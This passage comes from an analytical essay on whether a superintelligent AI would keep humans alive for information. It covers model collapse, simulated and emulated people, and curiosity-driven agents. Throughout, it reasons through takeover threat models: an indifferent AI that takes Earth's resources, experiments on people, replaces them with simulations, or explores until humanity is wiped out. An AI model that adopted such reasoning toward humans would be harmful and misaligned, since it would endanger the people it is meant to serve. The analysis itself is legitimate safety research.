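A narrower version of the complexity argument survives, which is that humans could supply contingent facts that the AI cannot compute. But a rock could too, so the AI would need a reason to care about facts from humans in particular. Here the argument becomes circular, because facts about what people will do next matter a great deal to an agent that has to live with people, negotiate with them or defend itself against them, but most of these facts no longer affect anything if the people are gone. The main exception is that they could be evidence about other evolved species, but this is a much weaker claim than that anything new from humans might prove decisive.

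Complexity may also be less scarce than it looks. Jupiter's storms are hard to predict in detail, although much of that detail may be noise. Forests, reefs and soil bacteria are full of learnable structure, and they would carry on without people. If the AI should preserve Earth because it is complex, it has a reason to protect the biosphere but no special reason to protect humans, who are changing the biosphere faster than any other species. The AI's own descendants could become another source of unplanned events as they spread over many star systems and adapt to local conditions.

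Even if the AI does want a steady supply of surprises, free and comfortable humans are unlikely to be the arrangement of the Earth's matter that produces the most useful ones. It might get more from people forced to be inventive, from organisms engineered to be complex and obedient, or from a purpose-built machine. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that, for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because even if nearly everything else in the argument is right, the result is still no people, or people in a terrible condition.

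The AI could learn from a source it designed itself. Some designs would return only what the designer put in, as a defender can argue, but rule 54 shows that a designer can know a rule completely and still learn from what it does. The AI could also feed random physical noise into the design, or let it evolve. It could not design a substitute for the facts about humans in particular, so the defender needs to identify a decision that depends on those facts.

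The advice to interfere as little as possible doesn't follow either, because scientists also learn by intervening. People do sometimes protect what they study. They sterilise Mars probes to avoid contaminating the planet, and India restricts contact with isolated tribes in the Nicobar Islands. But an AI that wanted to know how societies work could divide people into groups and vary their food supply, laws or language. It would have a reason to leave civilisation undisturbed only if it wanted to learn how an undisturbed civilisation behaves.

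### Do AI systems need fresh human data?

Results from AI training seem to support the idea that outside data is valuable. The best-known is *model collapse*, in which AI models get worse as each generation trains on the last one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took a language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then had it continue each passage of 64 tokens, or word fragments, to produce an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations trained on none of the original articles still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also received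 a random tenth of the original data, the loss was minor.

Rare material disappears first. If each generation of models draws a limited number of examples, something that occurs less than once per sample on average will often be missing, so the next model cannot learn it. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, an outcome with a 1 per cent share has a 99 per cent chance of eventually vanishing. If the process runs for long enough, only one outcome is left.

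Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, generated new stories from each model, and then either replaced the old stories or added the new ones to them. The error rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the original data protected the models even though no human had written it.

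They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the error grows without limit. When the data accumulates, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much, and since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65, the total error stays bounded. If the AI generates a larger and larger dataset but discards the original, round *i* adds 1/*i* as much, and the total grows without limit, though slowly. But in the experiments with images, models that generated faces still deteriorated a little when data accumulated, and lost details such as glasses.

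Researchers disagree about whether an old archive of real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. It also cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, so each round of training may need fresh real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that regularly adding new real data prevents it. Xie and Hu conclude that mixed training is stable only while the share of synthetic data stays below a limit that depends on the task. If accumulation only delays collapse, there is some case for a continuing supply of new real data. But an AI whose latest models had drifted could also start again from the archive, which the models in these experiments could not do.

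Self-play gives a different kind of evidence, because the system tries to improve at a task without having to imitate anyone. AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess determine who has won. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. A model invented small programming puzzles and tried to solve them, and a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model received the most reward for inventing puzzles that it solved only occasionally, and none for those it always or never solved. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of mathematics and programming. The method slightly outperformed others that used tens of thousands of human-written examples. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so this shows that they could improve without further human exercises, but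 not that they could have done without the earlier text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence may learn little from tasks set by humans.

Closed loops of this type often stall. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) reports that the part of a system that sets the problems may drift towards trivial ones, such as a function that returns its own input. It argues that a loop with no outside data, or with a fixed dataset, can draw on only a finite amount of information, and that a system should look for new sources if it is to keep improving. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) tested one remedy, in which a model read a document, wrote a question about it, and then tried to answer the question without the document. Training with documents raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score from 35.8 to 43.9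 per cent, while self-play without documents raised it to 40.7 per cent. Self-play alone therefore produced about three-fifths of the gain, and adding human writing produced the rest.

The documents in that experiment came from a fixed collection of 20,000. *SPADE* (2026) extends the method to whole practice environments, which one part of the system designs for another. In each round, the designer receives freshly sampled human documents to help keep the environments varied. These are drawn from collections of 5,000 to 15,000 stored documents on mathematics, science and programming, so nobody had to write anything new. Both results are therefore evidence for the value of the existing stock of human documents rather than a continuing flow of new ones.

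### From today's training to a superintelligence

We can't infer a superintelligence's needs from these experiments. Shumailov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted Wikipedia, and a model that stops seeing human text will naturally get worse at predicting it. That decline matters to a company whose customers are people. A superintelligence that no longer had to talk to people could let the skill decay, or keep an old copy of itself that still had it.

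Current language models also learn mainly from text because text is plentiful and easy to collect. A closed loop lacks an outside source of information, but that source need not be human. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it was a programming language. For an AI with telescopes, laboratories and factories, it could be the rest of the universe. Such an AI could learn from a failed experiment that one of its beliefs about chemistry was false, without help from a human chemist.

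A superintelligence might also need fewer examples than today's models. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads. If a superintelligence learned at least as efficiently as a child, it would run out of new things to learn from additional humans much sooner than current training suggests.

However, a more capable learner can also find more in the same data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, so the model only had to play the moves through. The other gave the position first, so the model had to work out how the game might have reached it. With little computing power, the models learned about the same amount from both formats, but with more computing power they learned considerably more from the harder one. A superintelligence might likewise keep finding things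 in human history, language and biology that no person has noticed, and do so for a long time, but it could find them in a copy of the data.

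## Whether simulated humans could replace real ones

An AI cannot work out what people would do next from an archive of everything they have done. The case for keeping living humans therefore rests mainly on the new information they would keep producing, but a good enough simulation would produce new information too. The forum post *AI Needs Us?* makes the strongest case that no simulation could be good enough, based on Kolmogorov complexity, computational irreducibility and chaos.

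The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data *x* is the length of the shortest computer program *p* that prints it:

K(*x*) = min { length of *p* : *p* prints *x* }

A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Most strings of bits have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The post suggests that the shortest full description of a human life might be as long as the life itself.

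A process is *computationally irreducible*, in Stephen Wolfram's term, if nobody can find its later states without working through the steps in between. A clock is reducible, since simple division gives the position of its hands a thousand years from now. Rule 30, which the language model in Finzi and colleagues' experiment could hardly learn, appears to be irreducible. According to the post, human society is probably irreducible too.

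*Chaos* means that small differences grow exponentially. A difference *d* at the start becomes roughly *d* × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow. If *D* is the largest error a forecaster can accept, the forecast is useful until

*T* = ln(*D*/*d*) / λ

Each extra digit of precision in the starting measurement therefore extends the forecast by the same fixed amount. The post illustrates this with the physicist Michael Berry's work on colliding balls. To predict a billiard ball's ninth collision, you would have to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and to predict the 56th, for every particle in the universe.

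The post's argument then runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence wants to learn as much as it can, because knowledge gives it power.
2. No description shorter than humanity itself captures everything about humanity.
3. Nobody can find out what humanity will do without letting the process run.
4. Any error in the starting point grows until the prediction fails.
5. An AI's model of humans will therefore always miss things that real humans would reveal.
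6. Destroying humans would end that source of knowledge, so the AI keeps them.

An AI that wants knowledge only as a means would accept the first step only up to a point, since it has no use for facts that never change its decisions. A commenter on the post also objected that the argument proves too much. The commenter reasoned that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have a reason to turn human bodies into computers. The post's author replied that such an AI would prefer to study more complex things.

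Pi also shows that the first two ideas are independent. A short program prints its digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but the program has to run longer to print more of them. A record of coin tosses has no short program, but anyone can read the last toss without going through the others. A process can therefore be irreducible and still have a short description, and the short description makes the process easier to copy.

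### Running the process somewhere else

Kolmogorov complexity determines how large an exact record has to be, and for human behaviour that size is manageable. Clark (2024), in a newsletter about AI research, reports an estimate by Caltech researchers that a human being's information throughput is about 10 bits a second. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years would produce about two gigabytes. Eight billion such lives would fill about 17 exabytes, or three times as much as the same people's genomes. By Turchin's estimate of storage density, that would fit into some milligrams of material even uncompressed. Brains contain much more than people express, but the size of the record alone gives the AI little reason to keep real humans.

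If a process is irreducible, something has to run it to get the result, but that doesn't have to be the original system. Two computers that apply rule 30 to the same starting row get the same result, and the faster one gets it first. The post cites Wolfram's view that a predictor can't be more sophisticated than the system it predicts, but a predictor that is equally sophisticated would be enough. An irreducible process can also have predictable averages. For example, a simple law gives the air pressure in a room even though nobody can follow every molecule.

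Chaos is a more serious obstacle. The AI could never measure the starting point exactly, so its simulated humanity would soon diverge from the real one, but the simulated history could still be one that such a species might have had. Similarly, meteorologists can't forecast whether it will rain on a given day next June, but they can estimate how often June is wet by running a climate model many times from slightly different starting points.

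For some questions, this would be better than watching real people. Suppose the AI wants the average of some outcome over all the histories a species like ours might have. Let σ² be the variance between histories and *b* the model's systematic error, or bias. The average of *n* independent simulated histories has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*

The real history has no such bias, but it is a single sample, so its expected squared error is σ². With enough runs, the simulation is the better source whenever *b* is smaller than σ, that is, whenever the model's bias is smaller than the typical difference between one history and another. The AI needs evidence about real people to reduce *b*, because extra runs don't change it.

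### Which questions need the actual humans

| What the AI wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|
| What these particular people will do next year | The people themselves |
| What a particular person remembers | That person's brain, or a detailed enough scan |
| How often a species like ours breaks treaties or builds a dangerous AI | A model that gets the frequencies right |
| How people would respond to an offer nobody has ever made them | A good model, and some real people to test it on at first |

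The post argues that a rough model would not be enough, because a small innovation or cultural shift could throw it off and complex systems often depend on rare events. That is a good answer for the first row of the table. But an AI needs to know exactly what people will invent next year only if people will still exist then. To prepare for other civilisations, it needs to know how often such surprises happen and how large they tend to be.

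A simulation may also be accurate enough to replace real people even if studying them would be more accurate. In the earlier example of the strangers who might be friendly or hostile, each percentage point of accuracy above about 61 was worth 0.46 to the AI. If studying real people gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time and a simulation did so 78 per cent of the time, the real people would be worth 0.92 more to the AI than the simulation. The AI would use the simulation if it would lose more than that by keeping the people.

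A simulation could replace real humans if it led the AI to the same decisions as information from real humans would. The post is right that a map differs from the territory, but a simulation can leave out a great deal and still meet that standard.

### Checking the model against real people

The AI has to *calibrate* its model, which means comparing the model's predictions with what people do to measure its errors, then correcting them. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argues that the AI needs some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but will not need humans once it has succeeded. The post's author doubts that it could succeed.

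The value of each further check should fall as the model passes more of them. If the AI initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, as in the earlier example about civilisations, then after *n* checks without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 12 after ten checks, 1 in 1,002 after a thousand, and about 1 in a million after a million. The expected loss from relying on the model falls at the same rate, and so does the maximum value of another check.

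The AI could do many of these checks without living people, by hiding part of its archive from the model and comparing the model's predictions with the hidden part. Living people would be most useful for situations with no precedent in the archive. A model that predicts city dwellers on Earth perfectly might fail for people who grew up in a space habitat, and the AI could find out only by raising some people in one. This is a reason to keep a sample of people for experiments, but it weakens as fewer situations that matter to the AI remain untested.

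Human scientists also use small samples to build models of this type. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train a model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of brain scans, collected from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The article says the project's usefulness and feasibility remain in question.

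One suggestion in the comments on *AI Needs Us?* is that the AI could run "physical simulations", in which real humans live on thousands of planets under an artificial sky. Each planet would have its own history, so the AI would no longer be limited to a sample of one human history. Using real humans would also remove the model's bias about human nature, but each history would require a separate planet.

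### How well language models predict people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 adults in the United States. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in questionnaires, and played economic games for real money. In the fullest version, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview and questionnaire answers, except the answers it had to predict, and asked it to respond as that person would. The model did not see the person's choices in the games. Two weeks later, the people answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

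In the original version of the study, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports, the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several methods:

| Way of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
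|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same, and trained on other people's answers to the questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulations' score of 72.8 per cent is 92 per cent of what people achieved in predicting themselves. This ratio overstates their performance, because guessing the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time. The simulations' margin over that baseline is two-thirds of people's margin. A small part of the interview provided most of its benefit. When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

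The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average in the economic games. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people who played again differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players acted too much like the earnings-maximisers in economics textbooks. This matters for the AI in the example of the strangers, which would want to know whether people cooperate when they have to give something up to do so. In five psychology experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well but made the typical effect 4.9 times too large.

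Simulated people are also too similar to one another. Their survey answers had only 87 per cent of the real spread, which supports the post's point about outliers. If a trait follows a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the average. In a simulated population with 87 per cent of the spread, only about one in 470,000 would be that extreme, so an AI that relied on it would underestimate the number of such people by a factor of about 15.

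Critics of "digital twins", models meant to answer as particular individuals, have found that the models give stereotyped answers. Park and colleagues found the same when the model had only demographic facts about a person. Its answers matched those of a generic simulation, representing nobody in particular, 75 per cent of the time, and the person's own answers only 61 per cent of the time. When the model had the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time. The stereotyping therefore seems to come largely from giving the model too little information.

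For questions about frequencies, the AI would need a model of people in general. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. For participants outside the training data, the model gave the choice each person made a probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric average), against 57 per cent for specialised psychological models, and it did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the task. The training data had no gambling games with exactly three options, but on one of these Centaur gave people's choices a probability of 66 per cent, against 38 per cent for the specialised model.

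Centaur does not always generalise so well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a task outside its training, in which people sort cards and have to notice when the sorting rule changes. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by dropping correct ones.

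Other critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that it reproduces the human mixture of planning and habit in one well-known task without an explicit mechanism for planning. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same thing in every experiment, completing a story about somebody taking part in one. The paper accepts that such models may get better at predicting some patterns of behaviour.

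An indifferent AI would not need a theory of the mind if its predictions were good. But a model that has learned only the regularities in its data may fail in situations the data doesn't cover, as Centaur did at card sorting. In those situations, it would be safer to copy whatever produces the behaviour.

### Copying the brain itself

An *emulation* is a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that the behaviour must arise from the same internal causes as in the original. The report contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

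An emulation can be faithful without matching its original exactly. A person's brain responds a little differently to the same stimulus each time, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal to tolerate any deviation smaller than this variation. Chaos would still make the copy and the original diverge, much as the same person's day might have gone differently.

The most complete attempts to simulate a brain so far copy the fruit fly's. In 2024 researchers finished a map of all 139,255 neurons in an adult fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them, and another group turned it into a working model. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the group took the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from the map. A machine-learning system predicted which chemical each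 connection uses. The group assumed the same firing threshold and timing for every neuron, because nobody can measure these for each cell. When researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, some were right and some were wrong.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body that walks, grooms itself and feeds. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the simulation's limits. The model uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. The developers set by hand how strongly those few neurons affect movement, and separately trained controllers move the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Simulating a fly is difficult partly because the brain does not control the body alone. The Transmitter's *Local circuit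 loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's whole nervous system in which many local circuits jointly coordinate behaviour.

Mouse brains are much harder to emulate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate one, with its 70 million neurons, within two years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the emulation report, estimates that mapping the connections alone would take about five years and 100 million dollars, even with recent advances, so Eon's schedule looks optimistic. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, that required one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

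The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers have simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors, but it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its wiring was largely guesswork because, as Asimov Press explains, it came from a scan of one researcher's brain at a resolution a million times coarser than a single cell.

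A full map of the connections would still not show how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain may be permanently impossible. An emulator would therefore have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, using rules learned from smaller brains and samples of tissue. Living people could help calibrate those rules by providing recordings to test them against. The essay's author expects the first human emulation within a few decades, assuming human researchers do the work. A superintelligence would presumably be faster.

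### What a simulated person costs in energy

A human body runs on about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 100 watts. The power an emulation would need depends on how much detail it has to include, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for a human brain.

This estimate assumes that recent chips perform 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, roughly the peak efficiency of an Nvidia Blackwell processor working with 16-bit numbers. That figure leaves out cooling and the movement of data between chips. The physical limit is based on Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, it releases at least 2.9 × 10^−18 joules.

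| Operations per second | Power on recent chips | Power near the physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 500 watts | 0.003 watts |
| 10^18 | 500 kilowatts | 3 watts |
| 10^30 | 5 × 10^17 watts | 3 × 10^12 watts |

In every row of the table, an emulation on recent chips would use more power than a human body. Near the physical limit, the body's 100 watts would power about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, so an emulation that needed fewer would use less power than the body. An emulation that needed 10^30 would use 30 billion times more. If the behaviour of individual molecules mattered enough to require that many operations, a living brain would be by far the most energy-efficient way to run the process. This is the best remaining version of the argument from irreducibility, but nobody has established that brains depend on molecular detail to that degree. A computer that avoided erasing bits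 could, in principle, go below the figures in the last column.

Present-day simulations are far from what either column describes. If each of the 14,000 processors in the human-scale model drew 300 watts, simulating one second of brain activity took between 270 million and 500 million joules. A human body uses 100 joules per second.

An AI could also save energy by pausing an emulation whenever it had no questions, whereas a living person keeps using energy between experiments. It could restart the emulation from the same moment a thousand times and ask a different question each time. For many questions, it could use a model the size of Centaur instead of an emulation. Such a model performs about 140 billion operations for each word fragment it reads. Predicting one choice from a description of 1,000 fragments would take about 70 joules at the assumed efficiency, which is less than the participant's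 body uses in a second.

Simulating whole histories would take more computation, but a superintelligence could probably still do it. In a 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation, Bostrom estimated that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. He assumed that the simulator would fill in the surroundings only as far as people noticed them. On recent chips, 10^33 operations would take 5 × 10^20 joules, slightly less than humanity uses in a year, and 10^36 would take a thousand times more. Near the physical limit of energy efficiency, 10^36 operations would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 17 seconds.

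These computing requirements depend on Bostrom's assumption that each brain needs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. If each brain needed 10^30, simulating history would be infeasible even for an AI that collected all the sunlight falling on the Earth. But the AI might not need to emulate brains for this purpose. A civilisation's average behaviour may depend on much less than the state of every neuron, and the AI could find out how much less by testing simpler models against recorded history.

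### Whether the replacements would be people

*AI Needs Us?* raises a further difficulty, taken from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. Sometimes a simulation of a society gives useful answers only if each simulated person thinks and reacts as a real one would. Whoever makes such a simulation may have created people, and switching it off may kill them. The post connects this with *mind crime*, Bostrom's term for wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computer.

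Philosophers disagree about whether simulated people would be conscious. Functionalists hold that anything with the right causal organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. On that view an emulation is a very good candidate, because it copies the causal organisation of a brain. Others think consciousness requires living tissue or a particular physical structure, so an emulation would behave like a person but feel nothing. Asking the emulation could not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone who reports having feelings would report them too, whether or not it has them. The case for consciousness is much weaker for a model like Centaur, which predicts people's choices without reproducing the brain processes behind them.

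The post presents the death of a simulated person as a problem for the AI, but an indifferent AI would lose nothing except perhaps some data, which it could save first. The death does matter to anyone asking whether humans would survive. If an AI kept only records and ran emulations from them, there would be no biological humans, but there might be billions of conscious simulated ones. The AI could copy, restart or delete them whenever this helped it answer a question. A commenter on the post points out that people who survived in this way would have no power and might suffer on a large scale.

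The more exactly a simulation has to match real people, the stronger the case that the simulated people are themselves people. An AI that needed to know how particular individuals would respond to something new might therefore have to create minds like ours to find out. If it needed to know only roughly how common each response is, it could use simpler models that probably feel nothing.

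## Agents that want knowledge for its own sake

An agent whose final goal is to learn would value a fact even if the fact changed none of its decisions, so it would place some value on one person's ordinary memories. Computer scientists have developed several designs for such agents, and Elon Musk has argued that a superintelligence with this goal would keep humans.

An agent that wants knowledge also gives up something different from a paperclip maker when it leaves the Earth alone. Instead of paperclips, it loses whatever it could have learned by turning the Earth into computers, telescopes or other minds. It therefore keeps humans only if they teach it more than the best other use of the same matter and energy would. Whether they do depends partly on how the agent measures knowledge.

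### An agent paid for compression

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to record it. A compressor is a program *p* that reproduces the agent's history *h*, and C(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits it needs to do so. Whenever the agent finds a better compressor, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

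reward = C(*p*_old, *h*) − C(*p*_new, *h*)

The agent tests both compressors on the same history, so it gets no reward for collecting more data unless it finds a pattern it had missed. Noticing the bias of the coin described earlier shortens the record of 1,000 tosses from 1,000 bits to about 470, so the agent's reward is about 530 bits. The next 1,000 tosses bring almost no reward, because by then the old compressor already allows for the bias.

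Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. He changed this the following year because such an agent might concentrate on noise, where its errors stay large however long it looks. Under the newer rule, a source is interesting only while the agent is still learning to describe it more briefly. An agent that stays somewhere dark gets no reward, because it soon predicts everything it sees and has nothing left to improve. An agent watching a screen of white noise gets none either, because it can never learn to predict what it sees.

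This limits the total reward an agent can get from a fixed record. As the agent replaces one compressor with the next, its rewards add up to the length of the first description of the record minus the length of the last. The total therefore can't exceed the length of the first description. If the agent began with the 17 exabytes that eight billion people would express in their lifetimes, it could get at most 17 exabytes' worth of reward from that data, however intelligent it became.

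Living people would add to the record, but the additions would be useful to the agent only if they contained patterns it had not yet found. Suppose the amount it learns from humans each year halves every ten years, while another use of the same resources would teach it something at a constant rate. If humans start out teaching it a thousand times as much as the alternative, the agent switches after about 100 years, and if they start out teaching it a million times as much, it switches after about 200. These numbers are invented, but under any steady exponential decline, a large initial advantage delays the switch surprisingly little. If human culture kept producing new kinds of pattern, the yearly gain would level off above zero, and the agent would keep humans for as long as that level stayed above what it could get elsewhere.

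Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest in humans. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he predicts that life will continue to fascinate some AIs, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but that most will be more interested in the opportunities in space. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs would at first want to understand life and their own origins completely. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he added, and other AIs would then be their most interesting sources of information.

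Schmidhuber finds some comfort in the idea that AIs that have lost interest in people might leave them alone. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent that is indifferent to a region still has a reason to take its resources. Schmidhuber himself predicts that robot factories will transform the solar system.

The design also favours a record of humanity over living people. Its first rule is to keep every observation as long as there is room. Since the agent is rewarded for finding better ways to compress old data, it could go on learning from that record long after the last human had died.

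### Agents that seek information about the world

A second family of designs measures knowledge by how much an agent's beliefs change. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an agent whose goal is to explore its world completely instead of collecting rewards. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to worlds that involve chance. Their agent starts with a probability *w* for each way the world might be and updates these probabilities as it observes. The information it gains is

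Σ *w*_after × log₂(*w*_after / *w*_before)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. Suppose the agent is considering two theories of how human societies collapse and thinks them equally likely. After watching for a century, it is 90 per cent sure of one. It has gained 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. However long it watches, it can't expect to gain more than 1 bit on this question, because it was only 1 bit uncertain to begin with. The same holds for any set of questions. The agent's total expected gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, so if that is finite, its gains must eventually dwindle.

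An agent can also seek *entropy*, which means that it gets more reward from an observation the less probable it thought that observation was. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent from finding out what world it is in. The agent would get one bit of reward from every toss of a fair coin, forever, and might well prefer a random number generator to human civilisation. The information seeker gets no reward from a coin it knows to be fair. Designers can therefore avoid this attraction to noise by rewarding information instead of entropy, but the agent will then lose interest in anything it has understood.

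Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their agent avoids actions that lead into traps it can never leave. It avoids them because it would stop learning there. Human extinction would be hard to undo, but it wouldn't be this kind of trap, since the agent would lose one source of information and could still learn from the rest of the universe. If the agent expected to learn less from people over time, it could study them first and use their planet for something else later.

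*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a knowledge seeker can focus entirely on exploring, because it doesn't have to balance exploring against using what it has learned. A paperclip maker would stop studying people once further study would no longer lead to more paperclips overall. A knowledge seeker might study them for longer, but it would also have more reason to turn everything else, and eventually them, into scientific instruments. In their most general form, knowledge seekers consider every world that a computer program could describe. No physical machine could do that, so a real superintelligence would at best approximate them.

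### What thorough exploration would do

Schmidhuber sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) took it up in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The agents they studied seek reward, but explore so thoroughly that they are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any computable world, such an agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its position. They proved that for any event, with probability 1, either the event occurs or the agent eventually stops getting chances to cause it. They apply this to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also covers human extinction.

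The theorem rests on two assumptions. The agent can't rule out any computable world in advance, and the real world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gave up on some course of action after trying it a certain number of times.
2. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
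3. An agent that never made that try would do badly in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent must therefore try everything again and again, without end.
5. If each try has at least some fixed chance of causing an event, the event will eventually happen.

If each try had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 independent tries.

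A superintelligence need not explore like this. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward, may stop exploring when it estimates that the chance of a benefit is too small. In one example, the first of two buttons always gives half the maximum reward. The second either gives nothing until some unknown date and the full reward from then on, or never gives any. The agent starts by assigning a 50% chance that the second button will ever give a reward. If it tries that button at step 100 and gets nothing, that chance falls to 1 in 103, and the agent does better to stick with the first button. AIXI could leave humans alone for a similar reason. The theorem also gives no timescale for the disaster.

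It also doesn't directly cover agents that want knowledge instead of reward, but it is closely connected to them. Two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore by maximising the information they expect to gain, which Orseau's agents do all the time.

Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which uses a mentor, possibly a human, as a source of information. Mentee never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it is likely to let the mentor choose the action. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Such an AI would have a reason to keep its mentor, but the reason would weaken as it learned.

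### Musk's argument from information

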